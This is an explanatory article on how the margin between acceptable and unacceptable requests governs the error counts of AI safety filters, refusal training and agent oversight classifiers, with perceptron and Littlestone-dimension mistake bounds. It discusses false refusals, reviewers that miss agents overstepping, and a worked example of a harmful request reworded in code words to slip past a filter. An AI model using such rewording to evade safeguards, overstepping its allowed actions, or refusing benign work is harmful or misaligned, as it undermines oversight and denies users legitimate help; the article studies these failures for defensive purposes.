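# How the margin between acceptable and unacceptable behavior governs a learner's error count

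## Decision boundaries, margins and the two kinds of mistake

Classification means assigning each case to one of a fixed set of classes. In machine learning, a program learns to do this from labeled examples. Much of AI safety work involves classification with two classes, acceptable and unacceptable. For example, a chatbot answers or declines a request, and a filter passes or blocks a reply. How often such a system errs depends heavily on how wide the gap is between the two classes.

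The learner usually computes a score that rises as a case looks more unacceptable, then compares the score with a threshold. Hardt and Recht (2021), in the machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, show that the best possible two-class rule has this form, blocking a case x when f(x) > t, where f is the score and t the threshold. Frank Rosenblatt's 1957 perceptron worked this way. It combined 400 light readings from a 20-by-20 image into one weighted sum and chose a class according to whether the sum was positive.

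The decision boundary is the set of cases whose score equals the threshold. If the learner describes each case by two numbers, the cases are points on a plane and the boundary is a line or curve across it. With thousands of numbers, the boundary is a surface that can't be drawn, but the same geometry applies.

Such a system can be wrong in two ways.

| | The case is acceptable | The case is unacceptable |
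|---|---|---|
| **The system allows it** | correct | missed harm (false negative) |
| **The system blocks it** | false refusal (false positive) | correct |

Engineers usually report these errors as rates with different denominators. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable cases that the system blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of unacceptable cases that it lets through. Suppose 100,000 requests arrive and 100 of them are unacceptable. A filter with a false-positive rate of 1% and a false-negative rate of 10% will produce 999 false refusals but only 10 missed harms, because acceptable requests far outnumber unacceptable ones.

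Lowering the threshold reduces missed harms but increases false refusals, and raising it does the reverse. A filter that blocks everything misses no harm but is useless, and false refusals do damage well short of that extreme. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, warns against treating an unhelpful reply as automatically safe, since it can deprive people of information or leave legitimate work undone. False refusals also have a commercial cost. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models reports that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards were triggered so often.

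### Where the sorting happens

Three parts of a modern AI system do this kind of sorting.

In **refusal training**, the model itself learns which requests to decline. Developers further train a language model that can already follow instructions, using requests paired with replies. When a request is unacceptable, the paired reply is a refusal, usually with a reason. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) checked 256 examples from one widely used data set of this kind and found that most of the refusals open with a stock refusal phrase and then give a reason.

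A model trained this way has no visible threshold, but one can still extract a score from it. The method in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) starts from a fixed list S of refusal phrases, such as "I cannot", and adds up the probabilities that the model gives them:

P_refuse(x) = Σ_{y∈S} P(y | x)

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If the model opens with "I" half the time and follows it with "cannot" 40% of the time, the phrase "I cannot" adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the score. The list of refusal phrases will miss a refusal in unusual words. Because models normally pick their words partly at random, the boundary is soft, and a request with a refusal probability near one half may get different results on different tries.

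*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) defines over-refusal, or false refusal, as declining a benign task, however sensitive the material in it. Refusing to translate a threatening letter is therefore a false refusal. A reply that offers alternatives without doing what the user asked also counts as a refusal.

A **content classifier** is a separate model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. For example, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the biology classifiers for Claude Fable 5 as smaller AI systems that detect harmful outputs and requests for protected biology tasks. When a classifier detects either, a less capable model, Opus 5, takes over the request. A blocked request therefore still gets an answer, though a weaker one, so a mistaken block does less harm than an outright refusal would.

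*Exstill* (2026) describes an Anthropic classifier that scores the main model's reply token by token as it is written and halts it the moment the score crosses the threshold. Screening everything with a strong classifier takes a lot of computing, so newer systems work in stages. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents a design in which a very lightweight detector screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. This design adds about 1% to the computing needed.

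**Oversight** is the review, by people or models, of what an AI system does, as distinct from what a user asks of it. It matters most for agents, which run commands and change files on their own. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default asked the user to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people click through so many requests that they stop reading them. In auto mode, the company's alternative, a classifier model reviews every action before it runs and looks for destructive steps such as mass deletion of files, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code*. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces the change for most individual and team plans.

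Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives Anthropic's error rates for that reviewer as 0.4% false positives on real traffic and 17% false negatives on real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The number of dangerous actions the reviewer misses in a week also depends on how often the agent oversteps, which neither rate measures.

Several of these boundaries may apply to a single request in turn. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, lists input and output filtering separately from training a model to refuse. Anthropic tells Claude that it does not need to act as the last line of defense, because other safeguards exist. Each layer has its own score and errors, so "the boundary" always means a particular learner's boundary.

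### Three meanings of "margin"

Writers on this subject use "margin" for at least three different quantities. These quantities have different units, and a case can have a small margin by one measure and a large margin by another, as questions about household chemicals show.

Anthropic compares two messages that share a topic and much of their vocabulary. The first is "What common household chemicals can be combined to make a dangerous gas?" Claude should probably answer it, because most people who send it are curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find. The second is a request for detailed instructions for making dangerous gases at home, which Claude should hesitate to give.

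**The margin proper is a distance.** A learner turns each case into a list of numbers, its representation, and the margin of the case is how far that point lies from the decision boundary. For a straight boundary through the origin, the points where w·x = 0, Hardt and Recht give the formula

distance = |w·x| / ‖w‖

Here w is the list of learned weights, w·x is the weighted sum of the numbers in x, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The sign of w·x determines which side of the boundary the case is on, and |w·x|/‖w‖ is its distance from the boundary.

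A toy learner describes each request with two numbers. The first, x₁, measures how much the wording sounds like hazardous chemistry. The second, x₂, is positive if the writer wants to produce a gas and negative if the writer wants to avoid one. The learner's weights are w = (3, 4), so ‖w‖ = √(9 + 16) = 5, and it refuses whenever 3x₁ + 4x₂ is above zero.

If the curious question is at (2, −1.6), its score is 6 − 6.4 = −0.4, so the learner answers it, but its distance from the boundary is only 0.4/5 = 0.08. If the request for instructions is at (2, 1), its score is 6 + 4 = 10, so the learner refuses it, and its distance is 10/5 = 2. A slight rewording could move the curious question across the boundary, but the request for instructions is too far away for that.

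The division by ‖w‖ is necessary because a raw score depends on the scale of the weights as well as the point's distance from the line. Multiplying both weights by ten makes every score ten times larger but leaves the line and the distances unchanged. If the threshold is t instead of zero, the numerator becomes |w·x − t|.

When a line separates a data set correctly, the margin is the distance from the line to the nearest point, so a single point close to the line determines the margin for a set of thousands. Hardt and Recht also define a margin for the data set itself as the largest margin that any separating line could achieve, regardless of which line the learner found.

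The formula applies directly to some deployed systems. The first stage of the production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the main model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text), so its boundary is flat. The formula fits a model's own refusals less well. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares refusal across eleven groups of prompts, from hate speech to incomplete requests, and finds that it involves more than a single direction in the model's internal space. Where the boundary bends, the margin is still the distance to its nearest point, but no formula this short will give it.

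**The label margin measures how settled the right answer is**, and it does not depend on a learner. Let η(x) be the probability that a competent judge calls case x unacceptable. The label margin is |η(x) − 1/2|, which ranges from zero, when judges are evenly split, to one half, when they all agree. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) uses this quantity. Its "margin assumption" limits how many cases may have η close to one half and does not involve distance from a line, which explains some of the confusion over the word "margin".

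Suppose 95 of 100 judges would answer the curious question. Then η = 0.05 and the label margin is 0.45, nearly the maximum, although the toy learner put the question very close to its boundary. The case is hard for the learner but easy for people. The opposite can happen when someone asks how much gas two particular cleaning products would give off in a closed bathroom. Judges might split 52 to 48 in favor of refusing, a label margin of 0.02, while the learner responds to the chemistry and the quantities and refuses with a wide margin. Both requests can be called "borderline", but for different reasons, so it helps to say which is meant.

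The difference also affects how much a mistake should count. Audibert and Tsybakov measure a classifier against the best possible rule, which follows the majority label, and weight each departure from that rule by |2η(x) − 1|. Refusing the curious question has a weight of 0.9. Answering the bathroom question has a weight of only 0.04, because competent judges are split almost evenly on it and neither answer is much better than the other.

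η describes how judges label a request, not the share of its senders who have bad intentions. Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 different users sent the same message and choosing a reply that works as a policy for all of them. For some tasks, the policy should be to refuse even if only one sender in a million could do harm. Judges who accept that reasoning may almost all label such a request unacceptable while agreeing that nearly everyone who sends it is harmless.

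The safety margin is the gap a designer deliberately leaves between what a system may do and what would be catastrophic. The European Commission's code requires one when a developer judges whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin has to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that missed some of what the model can do, and people getting around safeguards.

Anthropic uses "safety margin" more concretely, to mean the band of biology requests that its classifier blocks even though they are very likely benign. At launch this band was so wide that Fable 5 turned away almost all biology questions. The August 2026 update narrowed it and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Hardly anyone would object to answering a question about how to read a lab result, so its label margin is large, but at launch it fell inside the safety margin.

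Such false refusals come from the policy, not from a failure to learn it, so more training toward the same rules would not remove them. In practice the two causes are hard to separate. Anthropic rewrote the rules to exempt benign uses and also retrained the classifier, which became better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones (those that could serve either good or harmful ends). The 85% figure covers both changes together.

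### The learner's boundary and the intended one

So far we have treated the toy learner's boundary as the one its designers intended, but the two are seldom the same. Designers state the intended boundary in words, and the learner has to reconstruct it from examples.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an openly available content classifier, points out that a list of forbidden topics does not specify a boundary, because a topic such as cyber abuse or self-harm contains both harmful and legitimate requests. HaloGuard's written rules therefore list, next to each harmful behavior, legitimate uses to protect, such as journalism, victim support and defensive analysis. Even with rules like these, the learner can base its decisions on words that tend to accompany harm rather than on the harm itself.

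The toy learner has done this. Suppose its designers cared only about whether the writer wants to produce a gas, so they intended it to refuse whenever x₂ is above zero. A request's distance from the intended boundary is then |x₂|. A third request, at (−3, 0.5), asks for the same instructions in code words instead of the language of chemistry.

| Request | Position | Learner's score | Learner's decision | Distance from learner's boundary | Distance from intended boundary | Intended decision |
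|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which household chemicals make a dangerous gas? | (2, −1.6) | −0.4 | answer | 0.08 | 1.6 | answer |
| Step-by-step instructions | (2, 1) | 10 | refuse | 2 | 1 | refuse |
| The same instructions in code words | (−3, 0.5) | −7 | answer | 1.4 | 0.5 | refuse |

The curious question is far from the intended boundary but almost on the learner's, so the learner classifies it correctly by only a narrow margin. The request in code words is a missed harm, which the learner wrongly accepts by a margin more than seventeen times as large.

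An engineer can read a request's distance from the learner's boundary directly from the system, but not its distance from the intended boundary. Even to determine which side of the intended boundary a request falls on, people who know the rules have to look at it. If those people review only the requests with the smallest learner margins, they will spend their time on the curious question and never see the request in code words.

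## How a margin limits the number of mistakes

The toy learner in the last section already had its weights, but a real learner has to find them from labeled cases and makes mistakes along the way. Learning theorists count these mistakes in a setting called online learning. Cases arrive one at a time, and the learner decides each one before it finds out the correct label and adjusts. A mistake bound is a proven upper limit on the number of wrong decisions over the whole sequence, whichever cases arrive and in whatever order.

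The oldest mistake bound concerns Rosenblatt's perceptron. Hardt and Recht recount that Rosenblatt first noticed in experiments that if a linear function could sort a sequence of images perfectly, the machine made a limited number of errors before it got all of them right. In 1962 Albert Novikoff proved an upper bound on the number of errors, and the bound depends on the margin.

### The perceptron and its mistake bound

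Let the label y be +1 for an unacceptable case and −1 for an acceptable one. The perceptron follows three rules.

1. Start with every weight at zero.
2. When a case x arrives, compute w·x and block the case if the result is above zero.
3. If the decision was wrong, replace w with w + yx. If it was right, leave w alone.

The learner adds a missed harm to its weights and subtracts a false refusal. Either change moves that case's score in the right direction.

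Suppose the learner repeatedly sees the three gas requests from the previous section, labeled by the intended rule (refuse when x₂ is above zero).

| Pass | Request | Score | Decision | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which household chemicals make a dangerous gas? | 0 | answer (right) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | Step-by-step instructions | 0 | answer (wrong) | (2, 1) |
| 1 | The same instructions in code words | −5.5 | answer (wrong) | (−1, 1.5) |
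| 2 | Which household chemicals make a dangerous gas? | −4.4 | answer (right) | (−1, 1.5) |
| 2 | Step-by-step instructions | −0.5 | answer (wrong) | (1, 2.5) |
| 2 | The same instructions in code words | −1.75 | answer (wrong) | (−2, 3) |
| 3 | Which household chemicals make a dangerous gas? | −8.8 | answer (right) | (−2, 3) |
| 3 | Step-by-step instructions | −1 | answer (wrong) | (0, 4) |
| 3 | The same instructions in code words | 2 | refuse (right) | (0, 4) |

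From then on the perceptron gets all three requests right, and its weights never change again. It made five mistakes, all of them missed harms, and by luck ended on exactly the boundary its designers intended. The perceptron stops adjusting as soon as it stops making errors, so with other numbers it could have settled on a different line that also separates the three requests, perhaps one that passes very close to a request.

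Novikoff proved that the learner eventually stops making mistakes if every case has length at most R and some boundary separates the two classes with margin γ. The second condition means that there is a weight vector v of length one such that y(v·x) ≥ γ for every case. The learner isn't given v.

The proof, which Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013), in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, fit into a few lines, compares two quantities. One is v·w, which measures how well the learner's weights agree with the ideal ones. Each mistake adds yx to w, which raises v·w by y(v·x), and that is at least γ. After M mistakes, therefore,

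v·w ≥ Mγ

The other quantity is the length of w. An update changes its square to

‖w + yx‖² = ‖w‖² + 2y(w·x) + ‖x‖²

The learner updates only after a wrong decision, and then y(w·x) is zero or negative, so the middle term cannot increase the total. The last term is at most R². Each mistake thus adds at most R² to the squared length, and after M mistakes

‖w‖ ≤ R√M

Because v has length one, v·w can never exceed ‖w‖. So Mγ ≤ R√M, which rearranges to

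M ≤ (R/γ)²

The agreement between w and v grows in proportion to the number of mistakes, while the length of w grows only with the square root of that number. The agreement can never exceed the length, so the number of mistakes is limited.

For the three requests, R² is 9.25 and the intended boundary has a margin of 0.5, so the learner can make at most 37 mistakes. The proof works for any separating boundary, and the largest margin for these three points is about 0.8, which lowers the limit to 14.

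With R = 1, a margin of 0.1 allows at most 100 mistakes. Making the margin ten times smaller, 0.01, raises the limit a hundredfold, to 10,000. The formula doesn't include the number of cases or dimensions, so a filter that reads ten thousand numbers per request and screens a billion requests has the same limit as one that reads five numbers and screens a thousand, provided R and γ are the same.

This guarantee limits the number of mistakes but not their timing, so the hundredth mistake may come on the millionth case. Rachkovskij, Osipov and colleagues (2026), in *Multiclass Linear Perceptrons with Multiplicative Margins*, also caution that the limit can be very large. With R = 1 and a margin of 0.001, it is a million mistakes, which is useless to a team with 50,000 labeled requests. The perceptron also needs the correct label after every decision, but a deployed filter rarely receives a label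 showing whether a refusal was correct.

The perceptron setting is still relevant, although nobody trains a chatbot with the perceptron rule alone. Engineers often freeze a large neural network and train a linear classifier on its internal activations, as with the linear probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Rachkovskij and colleagues note that this works well enough to suggest that a flat boundary can often nearly separate the classes in a network's learned features.

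### Why no learner does better in high dimension

A cleverer algorithm might seem likely to beat (R/γ)². In the worst case it can't, if the representation has enough dimensions.

Suppose R = 1 and γ = 0.1, and there are 100 cases, each a list of 100 numbers. The first case has a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, the second has a 1 in the second position and zeros elsewhere, and so on. These cases are mutually perpendicular and share no features, so the learner can't infer anything about the others from the label of one.

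A boundary with margin 0.1 separates these 100 cases however they are labeled. Its weight for each case is +0.1 if the case is unacceptable and −0.1 if it is acceptable. The squares of the 100 weights add up to 1, so the weight vector has length one, and every case lies exactly 0.1 from the boundary on its correct side.

An adversary can therefore show the 100 cases one by one, wait for each decision and declare it wrong. A learner that doesn't use chance will make 100 mistakes, and the adversary's labels will still be consistent with the promised margin of 0.1. Guessing at random only halves the expected number of mistakes, because if the adversary sets the labels by coin flips, any learner will get 50 of the 100 wrong on average.

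The same construction works for any margin γ, using 1/γ² cases in as many dimensions. For a margin of 0.01, it uses 10,000 perpendicular cases and forces 10,000 mistakes, which equals the perceptron's upper bound. For a safety filter, this worst case would be a stream of requests in which each harmful request is harmful in an entirely new way.

A learner can make far fewer mistakes on real data. *Efficient Online Large-Margin Classification via Dual Certificates* (Ho-Nguyen, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that makes at most two mistakes when each class forms a cluster narrower than the margin. It keeps one representative point for each class and puts the boundary halfway between them. It may misclassify the first case and the first case of the other class. After that, any new case is closer to its own representative than that representative is to the boundary, so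 it can't fall on the wrong side.

On such data the perceptron can still make arbitrarily many mistakes. Its R is measured from the origin, so two tight clusters far from the origin give a large R even though they are easy to tell apart. Shifting every case by the same amount changes the perceptron's upper bound on mistakes, even though the distances between cases stay the same.

### A threshold on a line

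The perpendicular cases require many dimensions. With only one dimension, each case can be a number between 0 and 1, and the rule is to block every case above an unknown threshold.

With no gap between the classes, an adversary can force an unlimited number of mistakes. The first case is 0.5. If the learner allows it, the adversary declares it unacceptable, which puts the threshold below 0.5, and presents 0.25 next. If the learner blocks it, the adversary declares it acceptable and presents 0.75. The learner makes a mistake in each round, and the interval in which the threshold can lie halves, but it can always be halved again. After 50 rounds, successive cases differ by less than a trillionth, and some threshold still agrees with every label.

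This game ends quickly if the threshold lies in a gap that contains no cases. If the gap is 0.01 wide, for example, the learner needs to consider only 100 candidate thresholds (0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99), because one of them will sort every case correctly wherever the gap is.

The halving algorithm lets all the remaining candidates vote on each new case and follows the majority. When the majority is wrong, the learner discards every candidate that voted with it, which is at least half of them. If the learner starts with 100 candidates, the number falls in the worst case to 50, 25, 12, 6, 3 and 1. After six mistakes only the correct candidate is left, and the learner makes no more mistakes.

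When the gap between acceptable and unacceptable behavior is 0.01, the nearest cases can be as close as 0.005 to a boundary in its middle. With that margin, a learner could make 40,000 mistakes in 40,000 dimensions, but only six on a line.

Between these extremes the same halving idea works, with a longer list of candidates. In d dimensions, a standard packing argument shows that (1 + 2/γ)^d candidate boundaries are enough to include one so close to the true boundary that it decides every permitted case the same way. Halving errs at most as many times as one can halve that number, which is d·log₂(1 + 2/γ). For R = 1 and γ = 0.01 the figures are:

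| Dimensions | Mistakes an adversary can force (at least) | Ceiling for halving | Ceiling for the perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 15 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 76 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 765 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7,651 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 76,510 | 10,000 |

So the effect of a smaller margin depends on the number of dimensions. Making the margin ten times smaller adds a few mistakes per dimension when there are few dimensions, but can multiply the mistakes a hundredfold when there are thousands. *Learning Halfspaces With Membership Queries* (2020) gives a similar formula for a learner that chooses which cases to have labeled. In n dimensions, the learner needs on the order of n(log n + log R + log(1/γ)) labels.

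The number of dimensions matters when engineers decide what a system should learn. If they keep a classifier's score fixed and tune only its threshold, the system has one dimension to search, and a few dozen well-chosen labels may be enough. If they retrain the weights behind the score, it has to search every dimension of the representation. Halving is impractical for that search because, with ten dimensions and a margin of 0.01, it would have to keep track of about 10²³ candidates, while the perceptron stores a single list of weights.

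### Data that no boundary separates

Both bounds so far assume that some boundary classifies every case correctly, but with labels from real reviewers, such a boundary seldom exists. Halving then fails badly, because a single wrong label can make it permanently discard the best candidate. The perceptron's performance declines more gradually as wrong labels are added.

The bound for this situation compares the perceptron with any fixed boundary, given by weights u of length one, and any target margin ρ. Each case gets a penalty, called the hinge loss:

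loss = max(0, 1 − y(u·x)/ρ)

The loss is zero for a case on the correct side at distance ρ or more, 1 for a case on the boundary, and 2 for a case at distance ρ on the wrong side. Let L be the total loss over the cases that the perceptron gets wrong. Mohri and Rostamizadeh prove that

M ≤ (R/ρ + √L)²

When L is zero, this is Novikoff's bound again. Otherwise one may pick whichever u and ρ give the lowest figure.

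If R = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the ceiling on clean data is 100 mistakes. Suppose the data also include 50 cases that sit 0.1 on the wrong side of the best boundary. Each adds a loss of up to 2, so L is at most 100, and the ceiling rises to (10 + 10)² = 400. If those 50 cases sit 1.0 on the wrong side instead, each adds up to 11, and the ceiling rises to about 1,119. A few mislabeled cases far from the boundary can therefore raise the ceiling more than many doubtful cases near it.

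A second version of the bound, from Freund and Schapire (1999), replaces √L with the square root of the sum of squared losses. It is tighter when the losses come from cases that are on the correct side of the boundary but too close to it. For 100 such cases at half the target margin, each with a loss of 0.5, the first version gives a bound of 291 mistakes and the second gives 225.

Neither version of the bound limits mistakes to a fixed number on a long enough stream. When competent judges disagree about a kind of request, its label margin is small, and some of its labels will contradict any boundary. The total loss and the number of mistakes then grow with the number of requests.

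A learner can still do not much worse than the best fixed boundary. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) uses a finite list of candidate boundaries like the one above, but lowers the voting weight of a candidate that errs instead of discarding it. Over T cases in d dimensions, the learner makes on the order of √(T·d·log(1/γ)) more mistakes than the best boundary. The best boundary's count includes every case it doesn't get right by at least γ. For a million cases, ten dimensions and γ = 0.01, the excess is around 7,000 times a constant, which is probably about one percent of the cases.

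### The best possible mistake bound

Thresholds, flat boundaries and lists of candidates are all classes of rules. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the smallest mistake bound that any learner can guarantee, as long as one rule in the class gets every case right. It is named after Nick Littlestone, who introduced it in the 1980s.

The Littlestone dimension can also be defined without reference to a learner. The adversary's plan can be drawn as a branching tree. At the top is a first case, and below it are two more, one to present if the first label is "acceptable" and one if it is "unacceptable". The plan works if the labels along every path from top to bottom agree with some rule in the class, because the adversary can then contradict the learner at each step and still be consistent with a rule. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that works. For the 100 thresholds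 it is six, so halving was already optimal there.

If the deepest tree an adversary can use has depth D, the adversary can force D mistakes, and Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm never makes more. The algorithm keeps all the rules that agree with the labels so far, splits them by the label they give the new case, and predicts the label from the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. The two groups can't both have the same dimension as the whole set, because joining their trees under the new case would then make a tree deeper than the maximum. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension of the remaining rules by at least one. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives this proof and notes that the algorithm is very inefficient in general, since it has to compute Littlestone dimensions at every step.

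Flat boundaries without a margin have an infinite Littlestone dimension, for the same reason as thresholds without a gap. To add a margin, theorists leave each rule undefined within distance γ of its boundary and assume that no case falls there. *Tight list replicability bounds via a novel sphere covering theorem* (Blondal, Hatami and colleagues, 2026) notes that, when R = 1, the perceptron's analysis then caps the dimension at 1/γ², however many numbers describe each case. *Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) states the general principle that a learner with a finite mistake bound exists exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite, even for rules with undefined regions.

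The dimension applies when an opponent chooses both the cases and their order, and other conditions can be far easier. If a learner knows a finite set of cases in advance and may choose the order, it can go from the lowest number to the highest, answering "allow" until its first mistake and "block" after that. It then makes at most one mistake, even with no gap between acceptable and unacceptable cases. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026), which works out exact Littlestone dimensions for intervals and their unions, cites the result that learning a rule made of j separate intervals takes 2j mistakes under these conditions.

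### Whether anyone can predict a model's mistakes

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, apply the Littlestone dimension to language models. They imagine a table with a row for every token and a column for every safe response, with a 1 wherever the token occurs in the response. A model that answers a restricted request acts as an online learner that predicts at each step whether a candidate token belongs to the safest reply. The Littlestone dimension of the table is the best mistake bound the model could have.

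Computing that number exactly takes about n^(log n) steps for a table of size n, or about 10¹²⁰ steps when n is a million. Manurangsi and Rubinstein (2017) proved in *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* that even estimating it within a small constant factor takes almost as long. Their proof assumes the randomized exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic puzzles have no fast solution even for programs that use chance. Under stronger assumptions, Manurangsi (2022) ruled out polynomial-time estimates within any constant factor in *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique*.

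Spelda and Stritecky conclude that nobody can predict how many mistakes a model will make on a restricted request. They see an advantage in this, which they call safety symmetry. An attacker who can only send prompts and check whether particular tokens occur in the safe responses faces the same hard computation as an honest user, so the attacker can't predictably break the model's alignment. They therefore advise developers to keep the safe responses private, even when the preferences behind them came from public consultation.

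The hardness result is sound, but it supports much less than this. A rough upper limit is easy to calculate. If the table lists a million safe responses, halving will make at most 19 mistakes, since a million can be halved only 19 times before one response is left. Manurangsi and Rubinstein state this general limit. The hard part is finding the true value between 0 and 19.

The result is also a worst case over all possible tables. No fast method works for every table, but a particular developer's table may or may not be a hard one. Thresholds and intervals have exact formulas, and Novikoff's formula covers flat boundaries with a margin. Real developers also don't have such a table, since they train on examples and written rules and could never list every safe reply. When a short program defines the rules instead of a list, computing the dimension is even harder, which supports Spelda and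 Stritecky's view. But the difficulty is still in computing a ceiling on mistakes. Manurangsi and Rubinstein warn that their theorem does not make any particular application intractable, and they leave open whether an efficient learner could play optimally without knowing its own bound.

Spelda and Stritecky asked GPT-4o what follows from the hardness of computing the Littlestone dimension, and chose as the safe answer a 13-token sentence from Manurangsi and Rubinstein's paper. When the prompt only named the paper and the section, the model answered differently. When they attached the paper, the model's answer began with that sentence, and they could steer three other models the same way. These are single prompts, and they mostly show that a model will quote a document it has been given. They don't support the mistake bound of 13, which is just the length of the sentence in tokens. A tree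 of depth 13 has 8,192 paths and needs a different safe response for each one. The demonstration has only one safe response, and a class with a single response has a Littlestone dimension of zero.

A developer can estimate how often a model errs by running it on a sample of requests and counting the mistakes, without knowing its worst-case ceiling. Mohri and Rostamizadeh give a formula that does this for online learners and doesn't require their Littlestone dimension. It assumes that cases come independently from one fixed source. If a learner has made 10,000 mistakes in a million cases, one can pick out one of the rules it used along the way and state, with 95% confidence, that this rule will err on at most about 3.5% of future cases.

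Such an estimate assumes that requests are drawn from ordinary traffic, but attackers choose theirs. They also don't need to force as many mistakes as the Littlestone dimension allows. They can try prompts until one works, and a single success may be all they want.

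## Why cases near the boundary supply most errors

Novikoff's bound holds even when an opponent designs the sequence of cases, but most of the traffic a filter receives was not designed by anyone. When cases instead come independently from one fixed source, errors tend to concentrate near the boundary, and a worked example shows how strong this tendency is.

### Ten thousand cases

Suppose 10,000 cases have a true severity spread evenly from 0 to 1, and every case above 0.5 is unacceptable. The learner sees only an estimate, which equals the true severity plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.05. It blocks a case when the estimate is above 0.5.

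A case at distance m from the boundary goes wrong only if the random error is larger than m and points toward the boundary. The probability of that is Φ(−m/0.05), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. It is 50% on the boundary itself, 16% at a distance of 0.05, 2.3% at 0.1 and about 3 in 100,000 at 0.2. Adding this up over both sides of the boundary gives

expected errors = 2 × 10,000 × ∫₀^0.5 Φ(−m/0.05) dm ≈ 0.798 × 10,000 × 0.05 ≈ 399

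| Distance from the boundary | Cases | Expected errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.025 | 500 | 201 | 40% |
| 0.025 to 0.05 | 500 | 114 | 23% |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 1,000 | 75 | 7.5% |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% |
| more than 0.15 | 7,000 | 0.4 | 0.005% |

The fifth of cases within 0.1 of the boundary supplies 98% of the errors, and the nearest 5% of cases supplies half of them.

If no cases fall within 0.1 of the boundary and the 10,000 cases are spread evenly over the rest of the range, a learner with the same imprecision makes about 11 errors.

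The gap also increases the proportion of errors that a better learner avoids. With the band full, halving the standard deviation to 0.025 halves the errors, to about 199 in 10,000 cases. With the band empty, it cuts them from 11 in 10,000 to roughly one in two million, because the learner must now be off by at least four standard deviations, instead of two, to make an error.

This pattern doesn't depend on the normal distribution. In *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014) proved a general version for a learner that finds the k labeled cases most similar to a new one and takes the majority label among them. An average of k labels fluctuates by about 1/√k, so this learner is reliable wherever the local share of "unacceptable" labels differs from one half by more than that. They call the remaining region the effective boundary. With high probability,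 the share of cases where the learner departs from the best possible rule is at most the share in that region plus a small extra term. They also prove that the expected share of departures is at least a constant fraction of the share of cases in a similar region.

The effective boundary shrinks as data accumulate. Rittler and Chaudhuri (2023), in *A Two-Stage Active Learning Algorithm for k-Nearest Neighbors*, describe it as the part of the space where the distribution is too complex for n samples to be enough. If the share of "unacceptable" labels changes smoothly from case to case, the best k, the number of neighbors used, can grow as n^(2/3). Ignoring constants, a thousand labeled cases then allow k = 100 and leave cases with a label margin below about 0.1 in doubt. With a million labeled cases, k can be 10,000, and only cases with a margin below about 0.01 remain in doubt.

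### Imprecise learners and divided judges

In the example, every case had a definite right answer. Suppose instead that all judges call a case acceptable if its severity is below 0.4 and unacceptable if it is above 0.6. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the share η who call it unacceptable rises steadily from 0 to 1. An error is now a decision that conflicts with a randomly chosen judge's label.

Even the best possible rule, which follows the majority, now makes errors. It errs on each case with probability min(η, 1 − η), and the average of this probability over all cases is the Bayes error. Here it comes to 500 errors in 10,000 cases, all inside the band. No amount of training data will remove them, because the judges themselves disagree.

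The learner adds errors of its own whenever it departs from the best rule. Blocking case x conflicts with the judge's label with probability 1 − η(x), and allowing it does so with probability η(x). Picking the worse option therefore raises the chance of an error by the difference between the two, which is where Audibert and Tsybakov get their weight of |2η(x) − 1|. For a learner f and the best rule f*, this gives the excess-error identity:

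error(f) − error(f*) = E[ |2η(x) − 1| · 1{f(x) ≠ f*(x)} ]

The last factor is 1 where the two rules disagree and 0 where they agree, and E is the average over cases. Each wrong choice on a 51/49 case adds 0.02 expected errors, so 45 of them add as many as one wrong choice on a 95/5 case.

Applied to the example, the identity separates the two sources of error:

| Standard deviation of the learner's estimate | Departures from the best rule | Extra errors they cause | Errors the best rule makes anyway |
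|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 399 | 124 | 500 |
| 0.025 | 199 | 31 | 500 |
| 0.0125 | 100 | 8 | 500 |

When every case had a definite answer, 399 departures meant 399 errors. Now the same 399 add only 124. Halving the imprecision halves the number of departures but quarters the errors they add, because the remaining departures are on more evenly divided cases. If the imprecision shrinks the way an average's does, each halving takes four times as much labeled data. Two halvings reduce the total from 624 errors to 531 and then to 508, after which more data is hardly worth collecting.

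Mistakes near the boundary are frequent, but each one matters little as long as all errors count equally. If one missed harm counts as much as a hundred false refusals, allowing a case that 49% of judges call unacceptable is a serious mistake, and the majority label is no longer the best guide.

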